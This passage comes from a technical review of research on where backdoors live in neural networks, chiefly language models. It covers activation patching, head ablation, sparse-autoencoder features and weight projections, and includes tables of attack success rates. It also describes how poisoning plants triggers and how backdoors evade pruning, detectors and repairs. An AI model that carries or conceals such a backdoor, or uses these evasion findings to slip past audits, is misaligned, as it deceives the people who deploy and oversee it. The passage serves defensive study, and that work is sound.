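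The unrelated triggers can be patterns of the same size and brightness as the backdoor trigger that the donor never saw during training. If the hybrid also assigns images with these patterns to the target class, the inserted weights may respond to any bright patch. Alternatively, they may favour the target class regardless of the input, in which case the hybrid will often assign clean images to that class too.

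A stronger version of the test uses a donor with two backdoors that have different triggers and target classes. Inserting the subnetwork for one should transfer that backdoor and leave the other inactive. Panigrahi and colleagues found that grafts sometimes helped related tasks, which suggests choosing triggers with different degrees of similarity and testing in both directions. Their graft for MRPC, a paraphrase recognition task, helped with QQP, a similar task, but their graft for QQP did not help with MRPC.

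## Where triggers are found in language models

Most evidence about where a language model keeps a backdoor comes from changing activations while the model runs, not from moving weights. A transformer holds a list of numbers for every token position, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it:

h_i = h_(i−1) + a_i + m_i

Here h_i is the residual stream at one position after layer i, a_i is what the attention heads add, and m_i is what the MLP block adds. Only the heads move information between positions. If a prompt opens with "Quartz ledger:" and the model answers several words later, some head has to carry information about the trigger to the position where the answer begins. That head matters for the backdoor even if it would carry information about any other opening phrase equally well.

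### What activation patching measures

For a backdoor, activation patching copies one component's output from a run on a triggered prompt into a run on another prompt, which has a harmless phrase in place of the trigger. The analyst then computes

Δ = log p(y | other prompt, saved activation) − log p(y | other prompt)

where y is the backdoor's answer. If the substitution raises the probability of y from 0.01 to 0.20, Δ is about 3.0.

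A large Δ means a signal about the trigger passes through the component, but it doesn't show that the component's weights learned anything. For example, an existing head may only copy a pattern that a poisoned MLP wrote earlier, so inserting the head's weights into a clean model would not transfer the backdoor.

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated evidence from weights and evidence from activations for an ordinary skill, following instructions. They transferred either one component's weights or its activation between a base model and its instruction-trained version, then measured how much of an internal "follow the instruction" signal was restored. The components whose weights restored the signal tended to be in early layers, while attention heads in the middle layers collected the signal and passed it on. An analyst with only the activation results could easily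 have credited the middle layers with the skill.

Patching results also depend on the metric and on how the prompt is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that changing either could lead to quite different conclusions about which components matter.

### Early MLPs in GPT-2

*Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* (Lamparth and Reuel, 2023) is an early study of backdoors in toy models with 338,000 parameters and in GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million. The toy models learned sequences of words with no grammar, in which positive words follow positive words and negative words follow negative words, except that one positive trigger word turns the sequence negative. For GPT-2 Medium, the trigger was a three-word phrase, and a toxic sentence came later in the text. In both cases, Lamparth and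 Reuel poisoned 3% of the fine-tuning data.

To find the important modules, Lamparth and Reuel replaced each module's output with its average over inputs without the trigger. In the toy models, doing this to any one of the three MLPs stopped the negative continuations completely. Activation patching was less useful there because the substituted activations disrupted the model too much for the results to be interpretable.

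In GPT-2 Medium, the attack success rate (ASR) was the average probability of toxicity that a classifier assigned to the model's output after a triggered prompt. It was only 0.29 before any modules were changed, so the backdoor was weak. Replacing the MLP's output with its average in layer 2, 3 or 4 lowered ASR to between 0.13 and 0.19, while doing the same to the attention in those layers left it at 0.25 or 0.26. Averaging out modules after layer 8 had little effect. Removing the first MLP brought ASR to zero but made the output incoherent.

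They then replaced whole MLPs with a much simpler function:

f(h) = Σ σ_i (a_i · h) a_i

The vectors a_i are the main directions in which the module's outputs vary, and σ_i sets the strength of each. With a single term, the replacement computes how far h points in one direction and outputs a multiple of that direction.

In a toy model, replacing the first MLP with one such term restored the backdoor to its original strength. The exact match is partly due to Lamparth and Reuel having tuned σ to reproduce the original outputs. Reducing σ to 60% of its fitted value switched the backdoor off, and raising it to 110% made it stronger. As a check, they replaced an attention module in the same way and varied its strengths more widely, but the score rose only from 0.23 to at most 0.30. Replacing the first MLP also raised the model's loss from 5.46 to 6.25.

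The larger model was harder to control. Averaging out the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 together lowered the attack success rate (ASR) to 0.12. Two-term replacements gave an ASR of 0.19 or 0.07, depending on their strengths. The same kind of replacement in a clean GPT-2 produced an ASR of 0.03, or 0.06 when the researchers also altered the embeddings of the trigger words. Lamparth and Reuel describe their results as empirical evidence, not as proof that these modules are necessary and sufficient.

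One experiment froze a single MLP during poisoned fine-tuning. The attack success rate fell to between 0.12 and 0.14 whether the frozen MLP was in layer 2, 13, 16 or 22. Yet in the model trained without freezing, the MLPs in those later layers had hardly contributed to the backdoor. Freezing one layer changes what all the others learn, so a weaker backdoor is poor evidence that the backdoor would otherwise have been in the frozen layer.

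### A small set of attention heads

In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for the backdoor in single attention heads. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices. One backdoor changed the label of a news article, another produced a fixed refusal, and a third made the model comply with harmful requests.

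To score a head, they average its activation at the last token over triggered prompts, then substitute this average into runs on prompts without the trigger. If y′ is the backdoor's reply and has n tokens, the score on one prompt x is

score = P(y′ | x, averaged activation)^(1/n) − P(y′ | x)^(1/n)

The exponent turns the probability of the whole reply into a typical probability per token, so that long and short replies are comparable. If the probability of a four-token reply rises from 0.0016 to 0.0256, the per-token probability rises from 0.2 to 0.4, so the score is 0.2. The final score is the mean over many prompts. Scoring a known reply takes one pass through the model, whereas measuring ASR would require generating a reply token by token for every head.

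Most heads scored close to zero. Yu and colleagues then set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero, up to 32 of them, or about 3% of the total:

| Model | Backdoor | ASR, no heads removed | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Changed label | 100% | 95.2% | 29.0% | 9.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | Fixed refusal | 100% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 69.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | Harmful compliance | 75.8% | 11.7% | 7.8% | 3.5% |
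| Qwen2.5-7B | Changed label | 91.9% | 85.5% | 59.7% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed refusal | 100% | 87.5% | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful compliance | 78.9% | 77.3% | 66.8% | 54.3% |

The paper's main claim, repeated in its ICML 2026 version, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, is that ablating about 3% of the heads cuts ASR by over 90%. That holds for two of the six rows, both for Llama-2. For Qwen's fixed refusal, removing 32 heads reduced ASR less than removing 16. The researchers did not report a control with 32 random heads.

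For the backdoor that makes Llama-2 give a fixed refusal, patching one head in layer 30 raised the reply's per-token probability by about 20 percentage points, a very large effect for one head. But removing that head and 31 others left most of the backdoor working, apparently because other parts of the model can also produce the refusal.

Control through a single vector worked better. Yu and colleagues built a "backdoor vector" by summing the average activations of the top 32 heads on prompts with the trigger. They then added this vector to the residual stream at one layer on prompts without the trigger, or subtracted it on prompts with the trigger.

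| Model | Backdoor | ASR without trigger, vector added | ASR with trigger, vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Changed label | 48.4% | 1.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | Fixed refusal | 66.0% | 4.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | Harmful compliance | 85.2% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Changed label | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed refusal | 48.1% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful compliance | 26.6% | 55.9% |

Without the vector, ASR on trigger-free prompts was zero in every case. Adding vectors built from random heads raised it to at most 6.7%, and subtracting them lowered ASR only slightly, so the choice of heads matters. These figures are for the best layer in each case, which makes them somewhat optimistic. The vector had almost no effect after layer 27. Because the vector is a pattern of activations, its success gives little information about which LoRA changes created the backdoor.

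How concentrated a backdoor is varies widely among other models. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) presents a defence that first groups an unknown backdoor with known ones, and reports that disabling a single head in a few critical layers had a large effect. Parekh's *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) studies a GPT-2 model that reasons in hidden activations instead of words, and reports that no single head changed ASR by more than about 3 points.

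### Triggers that use the model's language heads

The Gaperon models are English-French language models whose developers added harmless triggers to the pretraining data. One sequence of three Latin words makes the models continue an English text in French, and another sequence makes them continue it in German. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) examined whether the versions with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters use separate attention heads for the triggers.

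They searched for two sets of heads, trigger heads and language heads. To find the trigger heads, they patched activations from prompts with the real trigger into prompts with a fake one, made of other Latin words and containing the same number of tokens. This is a better comparison than leaving the trigger out because it cancels much of the response to unexpected Latin. To find the language heads, they used no trigger and patched activations from French or German text into English text. In both cases they measured the probability of the first token of a continuation in the target language and kept the ten heads with the largest effect.

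The overlap between the sets, measured by the Jaccard index (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either), ranged from 0.18 to 0.43. With ten heads in each set, 0.18 means three shared heads (3/17) and 0.43 means six (6/14). Two random sets of ten would have an expected index below 0.01. Layer-by-layer patching showed that the model had combined the trigger words into a recognisable signal between 7.5% and 25% of the way through its layers.

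Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers work through existing language components instead of forming separate ones. The overlap supports this for the later part of the computation. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the three heads that stood out in both French tests were all near the end of the network, where one would expect heads that promote French words for any reason. Both tests measure the same kind of output, so they would probably identify such heads even if the trigger had its own detector earlier in the network.

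Removing the shared heads made the models much worse at predicting German text than removing random heads did, both after the trigger and after ordinary German. The models therefore needed these heads to some degree for German, but the heads were not specific to the trigger, so deleting them to remove the backdoor would also damage the model's German. For French, removing them had no significant effect in the two larger models, even though patching had ranked them among the most important heads for French. The researchers suggest that French is close to a default for models trained on so much of it.

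### Detecting a trigger and controlling it

A head or an MLP usually does several things at once, so some researchers use a sparse autoencoder to break activations into smaller pieces. This network is trained to reconstruct an activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large dictionary. Researchers can then set a feature to zero on triggered prompts or add its direction on ordinary ones.

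In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) searched for triggers inside the Gaperon models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. They built on a more detailed map of the French trigger in the larger model. In that map, early attention heads gather the trigger words into the last trigger position, the signal travels through the middle layers in a form that ordinary tests for language miss, and the final MLP turns it into a preference for French words. Disrupting the whole signal at the last trigger position can stop the language switch, but it can also harm the model's normal abilities, so they looked for smaller targets.

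They measured how well each feature distinguishes triggered prompts from translation requests and ordinary pretraining text, using F1, a score that reaches 1 when the feature is active on every triggered prompt and on no other text. They then compared features from three places in layer 15 of the larger model. The table gives the best result from many training runs for French:

| Place | Best F1 | French without the trigger, feature added | Fall in French on triggered prompts, features removed |
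|---|---|---|---|
| Attention or MLP output | 1.0 | about 2% at most | Little useful effect |
| Residual stream | 1.0 | 89% | 79 points |

A feature of an attention output could detect the trigger perfectly without influencing what the model wrote. In one of the residual-stream runs, removing the selected features lowered the rate of French on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%. For German, removal lowered the rate of German from 92% to zero, but adding a feature almost never produced German. Near the end of the network, the best French feature mostly tracked whether the model was about to write French, and removing it and the other candidates did not suppress the trigger's effect.

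These results came from autoencoders trained on data with about 1% triggered examples. When the data had none, steering with one of the learned features still made the model answer ordinary prompts in French 91% of the time. But reconstructing the activations reduced French answers on triggered prompts to 16% even before any feature was removed. An analyst who doesn't know the trigger could therefore find a general "write French" direction and mistake it for the backdoor.

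Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, asked whether quite different backdoors use the same features. They ran a clean model and a backdoored one on identical triggered prompts and ranked the features by how much their average activation differed. In Qwen3-8B, five features appeared in the top ten for at least two of three source backdoors. The researchers then tested these five on four backdoors they had not used in the search:

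| Backdoor | Largest reduction in ASR from suppressing one feature | Highest ASR without the trigger from adding one feature |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 100% | 39% |
| Harmful advice for one country | 81% | 78% |
| Wrong sentiment, fine-tuned | 96% | 91% |
| Wrong sentiment, inserted by editing weights | 42% | 30% |

No single feature did all of this. The feature that completely suppressed the refusal had no effect on the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor, and the feature that worked best on that backdoor reduced the refusal by only 44%. The paper also covers Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 models, and models across the three families range from 4 to 32 billion parameters.

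The shared features may not be specific to backdoors. Mahmoud and colleagues compared each backdoored model with the clean base model, so the differences also include the general effects of fine-tuning. In Khilar's experiments, two unrelated clean fine-tunes of one model had similar patterns of change. The weaker result for the edited model fits this explanation, but it would also fit a different backdoor mechanism. A matched clean model would help settle this, because if the same five features shifted there, fine-tuning would account for much of what the backdoors share.

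### When a lower ASR is not a repair

*Backdoor Attribution* measures ASR for the fixed refusal as the share of replies that contain one exact sentence. A model that still refuses in slightly different words counts as repaired, so searching only for the original sentence will overstate what ablation achieves.

When the experiment was repeated with replies graded as good, strange, wrong or refused, removing 32 heads from Llama-2-7B-chat lowered the usual attack success rate (ASR) to about 65%, but the model still refused about 99% of triggered prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, removing two heads left ASR at 99%, yet replies to ordinary prompts had already begun to get worse. ASR did not drop to 84% until four heads were removed, and it was still 74% with 32 removed. By then the model was also refusing some harmless requests that contained no trigger. No number of heads could be removed to weaken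 the backdoor usefully without harming ordinary performance.

The vector looks less effective on this test as well. One way to express the part of the backdoor that remains is

remaining effect = 1 − (good replies with trigger after repair) / (good replies expected without trigger)

In Llama-2, subtracting the vector raised the share of good replies to triggered prompts to 30.5%, compared with an expected 65.6%, so about 54% of the trigger's effect remained. The usual attack success rate (ASR) was nevertheless below 5%. Choosing the layer by lowest ASR also gave the wrong layer, 20, where most replies were a slightly shortened version of the same refusal. Subtracting the vector at layer 11 produced about ten times as many good replies.

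The objection applies to the measure more than to ablation itself. An analyst can answer it by grading the quality of replies to both triggered and ordinary prompts and by running general benchmarks. The grade on triggered prompts is the counterpart of recovery accuracy in image models.

*SafeSeek* includes versions of all three. It trains a mask over many units together instead of scoring them one at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a refusal backdoor, removing 3.6% of the attention heads lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 6.6%. On triggered prompts, the overlap between the model's replies and reference answers rose from 2.9% to 63.4%. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, stayed at about 73%. Comparing these results with the refusal results in *Backdoor Attribution* suggests that choosing heads jointly helps, though the model and the trigger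 were different.

In the same paper, one attack success rate (ASR) of 0% was misleading because the model had collapsed. The search had used a soft mask that it rounded only at the end, and the overlap with reference answers and the GSM8K score were also 0%.

*SafeSeek* also extracted a separate "backdoor circuit" with 1.7% of the units in the Llama model. Run alone, the circuit produced the refusal on all triggered prompts and almost no others, so it does not simply refuse everything. Its overlap with the cleaned model is also 1.7% of the units, so nearly the whole circuit must still be in the cleaned model, where it no longer triggers the refusal. Most of the circuit's units are therefore not the ones whose removal stops the backdoor. *SafeSeek* instead treats the small overlap as a sign that the backdoor is separate from ordinary abilities.

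### Model size, trigger and stage of poisoning

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Parameters | Trigger | Behaviour | Poisoning | Parts examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamparth and Reuel | 338,000 and 355 million | Word or three-word phrase | Negative or toxic text | Fine-tuning | Attention and MLP modules, embeddings |
| Yu and colleagues | 7 billion | Word, phrase or sentences | Wrong label, refusal, harmful compliance | LoRA fine-tuning | Attention heads |
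| *SafeSeek* | 8 billion | Short string, phrase or poetic style | Wrong label, refusal, harmful compliance | LoRA fine-tuning | Neurons and attention heads |
| Lasnier and colleagues | 1, 8 and 24 billion | Three Latin words | Change of language | Pretraining | Attention heads, residual stream |
| Antoun and colleagues | 1 and 8 billion | Three Latin words | Change of language | Pretraining | Features of attention, MLPs and the residual stream |
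| Mahmoud and colleagues | 4 to 32 billion | Phrases, passwords and context | Six kinds | Fine-tuning and weight editing | Features of the residual stream |

Some of the apparent disagreement arises because the studies searched different components, as the last column shows. A search limited to attention heads can't find an MLP, so the results for early MLPs in GPT-2 and heads in Llama-2 don't conflict. The two may be successive steps in the same kind of process.

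Model size alone explains little. In the Gaperon family, where the triggers and training are most alike, trigger heads overlapped with language heads at all three sizes. The type of backdoor made a larger difference within a single model. With 32 heads removed from Llama-2, ASR was 3.5% for one backdoor and 69.5% for another. Those two backdoors also differed in where the trigger appeared and how the researchers counted success, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the backdoor's behaviour.

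The effect of pretraining is even harder to judge, because both studies of it use the same models and the same language switch. A trigger learned in pretraining might share more components with ordinary abilities because the two develop together. Or the overlap might arise because the model already needs heads for writing French, in which case a trigger added by fine-tuning would use them too. Fine-tuning the same language switch into a clean model of the same design, then repeating the patching and removal tests, would help distinguish these explanations.

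## When a mask points to the wrong weights

An analyst usually chooses a mask using an indirect measurement, such as how far each weight moved during training or how strongly each neuron responds to the trigger. The resulting mask can include weights the backdoor does not need and omit some that it needs.

### A readable trace in weights the backdoor does not need

Khilar could read the trigger from weight changes, but undoing those changes left the backdoor working. The method starts from ΔW, the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect model and the same matrix in a clean fine-tune of the same base model. For each token k in the vocabulary, x_l[k] is the input that layer l receives when the token follows a short neutral opening such as "In the year". Khilar measures this input in the base model and averages it over five openings. The score

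σ_l(k) = average of ‖ΔW x_l[k]‖ over the layer's scanned matrices

is large if fine-tuning changed the layer's response to that token a lot. Because all fine-tunes of one base model tend to give the same tokens high scores, the method compares each score with the scores of the same token in pairs of clean fine-tunes:

z_l(k) = (σ_l(k) − clean mean) / (clean standard deviation)

Suppose a common word scores 9.0 and a trigger token scores only 2.6. On the clean pairs, the common word has a mean score of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so its z-score is 0.5. The trigger token has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so its z-score is 6 and it ranks first. Khilar tried both scores on three trigger designs and found the trigger in all three with the z-score, but in none with the raw score.

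A high z means that fine-tuning changed the response to a token by an unusual amount, but it does not show whether later layers use that change. The reset that left ASR at 0.97 also covered only part of the network, because the scan includes only the matrices that read a layer's input in layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. The odd-numbered layers, the output matrices and everything after layer 8 kept their fine-tuned weights.

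Wider resets, which implicated the first eight layers together but no group of four, locate the backdoor only roughly. Khilar reset layers cumulatively from the bottom up and needed 7, 9 and 15 layers to disable the backdoor in the three models tested. The early layers apparently hold several partial substitutes for each other, like the two trigger weights of 4 in the earlier example. Resetting 15 layers can also undo much of what the model learned about its ordinary task, so an analyst should measure clean accuracy at each depth.

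The trace can also remain after the backdoor stops working. One Qwen model lost its backdoor when further training on clean data changed its early layers, but the score still ranked a trigger token first. A useful check is therefore to run the same scan on a model whose backdoor no longer works. If the score stays high, it reflects past training and can't show that the backdoor is still there.

Hase and colleagues similarly found that locating a fact did not help them choose which layer to edit. They added noise to the subject of a sentence, restored the activations of five neighbouring layers, and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back. Across facts, the correlation between this recovery and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. One likely reason is that the editing method worked well at almost every layer. On average it achieved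 99% of the largest possible change at layer 6, and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* also tested a version of the editing task that matched its method for locating facts, with the same noisy input and target answer. In this version, where a fact was located did predict the edit's success to some extent, but the choice of layer was still a far better predictor.

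Hase and colleagues used activations to locate facts and then overwrote them, while Khilar located weight changes and then undid them. Repeating the intervention in layers that the map does not highlight is a check on both studies. If it works just as well there, its success in the chosen layer is weak evidence for the map.

One edit based on Khilar's trace did weaken the backdoor. In 17 models, Khilar removed the direction of the top-ranked token from the weights of layers 0 to 5, and the mean ASR fell from 1.00 to 0.14. Removing the direction of a random token left it at 0.65, and an extra epoch of clean fine-tuning left it at 0.99. But the edit may work simply by preventing the model from reading the token, which can disable a backdoor wherever it is stored. On six trigger designs, deleting the token from the prompt gave a mean ASR of 0.05, compared with 0.10 for the edit.

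### Directions that cut across single weights

A backdoor can occupy one direction in weight space and still involve every weight. Take the two-weight classifier again, with a = 2 for the clean feature c and b = 5 for the trigger t, but suppose the network receives two mixtures of them:

x1 = 0.8c + 0.6t

x2 = −0.6c + 0.8t

The weights that compute the same score are now w1 = 4.6 and w2 = 2.8. Suppose fine-tuning learned both the clean task and the backdoor, starting from weights of zero. For an input with c = −1, the correct score is negative:

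| Change to the model | Weights (w1, w2) | Score without trigger | Score with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4.6, 2.8) | −2 | 3 |
| Reset w1 | (0, 2.8) | 1.68 | 3.92 |
| Reset w2 | (4.6, 0) | −3.68 | −0.92 |
| Remove the trigger direction | (1.6, −1.2) | −2 | −2 |

Resetting w1 ruins the ordinary task and leaves the backdoor in place. Resetting w2 weakens the backdoor without removing it. ASR falls to zero and clean accuracy stays at 100%, but the trigger still raises the score by 2.76, more than half of the original 5. The attack fails only because the reset also strengthened the clean feature. An insertion test would reveal the mistake, because copying w2 = 2.8 into the clean model (1.6, −1.2) makes it misclassify every clean input.

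The last row uses a projection, which subtracts the part of the weights that lies along the trigger's direction, u = (0.6, 0.8):

w_new = w − (w · u) u

Here w · u = 5, so the projection subtracts (3, 4) and recovers the clean model exactly, which no mask of zeros and ones on w1 and w2 can do.

In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found such directions in models that answer questions about images. An adapter in these models turns the output of an image network into input for a language model. The researchers mostly fine-tuned the adapter alone, on 3,000 examples, of which 10% were usually poisoned. A trigger in the image then made the model produce a fixed phrase.

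Singular value decomposition writes the change in a weight matrix as a sum of separate directions, each with its own strength. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this method was used to compare the five strongest directions of a poisoned update with those of a clean one. For all six triggers, most of the poisoned directions were within 30° of the clean ones, but one was more than 70° away. The strengths were nearly identical in the two updates. Poisoning had therefore redirected part of the update without increasing its rank (the number of directions) or energy (the sum of squared weight changes). A method that detects only unusually large updates could easily miss this.

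Their repair needs the original adapter and some clean examples. It fine-tunes the original adapter for eight steps on 64 clean examples to estimate the clean directions. It then compares the ten strongest directions and removes those more than 50° from the clean ones:

W_repaired = W − ΔW D Dᵀ

where ΔW is the suspect model's change from the original adapter and the columns of D are the directions to remove. Yang and colleagues compared this with three pruning methods adapted from image classifiers, including CLP, which prunes channels with unusually large weights. The table gives the range of ASRs over the six triggers:

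| Method | LLaVA, captions | LLaVA, questions | Qwen3-VL, captions | Qwen3-VL, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | 0.6–86.9% | 0–97.9% | 1.2–96.9% | 0–99.8% |
| ANP | 8.8–86.0% | 0.2–99.0% | 95.7–100% | 94.9–100% |
| CLP | 1.0–59.8% | 4.1–94.3% | 94.0–100% | 93.4–100% |
| Projection | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Projection mostly preserved clean performance. The largest drop on the question task was from 70.2 to 61.4, for one trigger in LLaVA. Several backdoors kept a high ASR when the method compared only three directions. In a separate test with a backdoor in the image network, ASR fell from 96.9% to 6.8%, compared with a false-alarm rate of 2.7% for a clean model.

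An ASR of zero could still come from general damage to the model, so Yang and colleagues also removed equal numbers of other directions from the LLaVA captioning models. Removing random directions from among the ten strongest left mean ASRs of 37% to 71%, but individual results ranged from 0% to 100%. Removing the directions closest to the clean ones brought ASR to zero for two triggers but lowered caption quality. Success on all six triggers with little damage is therefore much stronger evidence than a single successful removal would have been.

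Keeping only the update's redirected directions gave a low attack success rate. This is equivalent to adding those directions to the original adapter, which has not learned the new task. The low rate is consistent with Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the backdoor depends on the surrounding task directions. A fairer test would add the redirected directions to a matched clean adapter, which already contains ordinary versions of the other directions.

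When the repaired models were retrained on poisoned data, the backdoor returned more slowly after projection than after pruning, which suggests that projection removed more of it. Without the same test on a clean model, it is hard to tell whether any of the backdoor remained.

### A failed trigger and a surviving backdoor

A repair can stop a network from detecting one pattern without changing how later layers respond to the signal that pattern produced. Suppose the trigger shifts an image's features by 5 in some direction, and the final layer's weights for the target class have a component of 2 in that direction, so the trigger adds 10 to the target's score. If a mask removes filters that detect the white square and reduces the shift to 0.5, the trigger adds only 1 and ASR falls sharply. But another pattern that still shifts the features by 5 in the same direction adds 10.

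Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, tested whether such patterns exist. They estimated the direction in which the original trigger moves features, just before the final layer:

d = (mean triggered features − mean clean features) / ‖mean triggered features − mean clean features‖

For each test image, they then searched for small pixel changes that made the network predict the target class and also moved its features along d. They ran this search on backdoored CIFAR-10 networks after two defences, BAN and NAD. BAN fine-tunes a network while disturbing its neurons, and NAD fine-tunes it to imitate a clean network's internal responses.

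| Original trigger | ASR after BAN | Alternatives after BAN | ASR after NAD | Alternatives after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| WaNet | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Blend | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Input-aware | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

Almost all of these models look clean when tested only with the original trigger. The alternative triggers also often still worked after fine-tuning on correctly labeled images containing the original trigger, a repair that directly teaches the network to ignore that trigger.

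The alternative patterns might also fool a clean network, as might the optimised changes that restored the target label after IMS. In an undefended CIFAR-10 network backdoored with the patch trigger, a standard adversarial search that ignored d produced the target label on 98% of images. A high success rate therefore does not by itself show that an alternative pattern uses the backdoor.

The feature direction d is meant to distinguish the two explanations. In a network with the patch trigger, Abad and colleagues took 100 clean images and moved their features along d without changing the pixels. The target's mean probability rose from about 7% to about 90% after 60% of the distance that the trigger moves features, and to nearly 100% after the full distance. Moving features along d therefore has a strong effect on the output. The search also follows d more closely than a standard adversarial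 search does.

This evidence is still incomplete. The experiment with moved features tests only the final layer. Moving a cat's features towards the average aeroplane features would also raise the probability of "aeroplane" in a clean network. In many cases, the standard search succeeded about as often as the guided one despite aligning less with d, so the network can apparently reach the target without following that direction closely. The researchers also optimised a separate pattern for every image, as an ordinary adversarial search does.

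A matched clean model would be the most useful comparison here. Abad and colleagues checked that the original triggers have almost no effect on clean networks, but they did not run the guided search on one. An analyst could apply the same defence to a clean network and run the search with the same limit on pixel changes. If the alternative triggers succeed far more often in the repaired backdoored model than in the clean one, part of the backdoor has probably survived. The evidence would be stronger if a single fixed pattern worked on most images in the repaired model and on few in the clean one.

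The study also suggests that a network's errors may not reveal the target class. When the researchers searched for pixel changes that caused any error, the target was among the classes the backdoored networks chose least often. This adds to the doubts about pruning methods such as AWM, which use error-causing patterns in place of an unknown trigger.

### Strong and faint traces

A backdoor's trigger partly determines how visible the backdoor is in the weights. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Koffas and colleagues (2025) compared 12 kinds of backdoor using trigger activation change, the measure introduced earlier of each neuron's response to the trigger. In the backdoored networks, a few neurons usually had much higher values than the rest, a pattern absent from clean networks.

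For ten of the backdoors, they then set the weights of the highest-scoring neurons to zero and varied the cut-off. In every case, at least one cut-off gave low ASR and high clean accuracy, so all ten had prominent neurons that the ordinary task didn't need. But finding these neurons required the real trigger, and choosing the cut-off required a way to measure ASR.

Methods that do not know the trigger were much less consistent. These are some of the ASRs after pruning for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training data poisoned:

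| Trigger | Fine-Pruning | ANP | CLP | RNP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-aware | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| WaNet | 4.6% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| Coarser colours (BPP) | 18.9% | 3.0% | 1.9% | 5.8% | 7.4% |
| Patch (BadNets) | 71.7% | 1.1% | 49.0% | 13.8% | 33.9% |
| Blend | 100% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 58.0% | 39.7% |
| Adap-blend, a harder variant of Blend | 95.5% | 67.7% | 99.6% | 1.6% | 66.1% |
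| Narcissus, an optimised pattern with true labels | 96.5% | 49.2% | 97.8% | 94.6% | 84.5% |

WaNet and BPP triggers are hard to see in an image, but they were among the easiest to prune. The researchers suggest that a trigger that barely changes the pixels needs a strong internal response to change the label, so the neurons involved are more prominent. The Narcissus pattern probably resembles features the network already uses for the target class, so poisoning would need to change the network less.

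The one low figure for Adap-blend is misleading, because RNP also reduced clean accuracy from 92.7% to 78.6%. Results for the easier triggers also vary between settings. CLP reduced WaNet's ASR to 2.1% on CIFAR-10 but left it at 99.8% in a different network trained on 200 ImageNet classes. For the Input-aware trigger, ASR was 0.7% in the first setting and 84.5% in the second. Even on CIFAR-10, ANP reduced Blend's ASR to 0.3% in one evaluation, while Lin and colleagues measured 84.9%.

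When a pruning method fails to remove a backdoor that the analyst planted, ranking neurons by their response to the known trigger can help explain why. If pruning by that ranking removes the backdoor with little harm to the ordinary task, prominent neurons exist and the method missed them. If it also noticeably harms that task, the backdoor probably shares its neurons with the task. The second result occurred with another backdoor, which the researchers had designed to avoid prominent neurons. Its attack success rate still averaged 91.7% after the four pruning methods.

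Weight changes can also hide a trigger from a detector. Khilar reports that someone who controls training and knows the token score can keep the trigger from ranking first without weakening the backdoor. Finding no trace is therefore much weaker evidence than finding one, particularly when the trainer is untrusted.

### Limits on what weights can reveal

Some limits on detection are mathematical. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) introduced backdoors that no efficient test can detect. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) extended such a guarantee to pretrained image classifiers. Their guarantee holds even when the tester has all the weights, under a standard assumption that a certain statistical problem is hard. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026)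 proved a version for some networks that holds however much computing power the tester has.

Weights outside a mask can also suppress a backdoor encoded inside it. Guo, Brau and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Silent Until Sparse* with models whose average ASR was below 5% when complete and above 95% after a standard form of pruning. An ASR that rises when weights are removed is a sign of this suppression. A low ASR in the complete model therefore does not show that every part of it is free of the backdoor, and a model that will be pruned before use should also be tested after pruning.

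In all of these results, someone designs the weights or controls how training sets them. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that ordinary poisoning cannot hide the trigger rule in the same way. The rule can be written as a function V, where V(x) = 1 if input x contains a trigger and 0 otherwise. Under Kaneko's definition of poisoning, the model learns about V only from the labels of the training examples.

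Suppose training on a labelled sample S installs the backdoor successfully. A defender with an equally large labelled sample can run the same training procedure and check whether the new model shows the backdoor behaviour on any given input. The new model then serves as a copy of the rule, with

error = (share of triggers missed) × P(trigger) + (share of false alarms) × P(no trigger)

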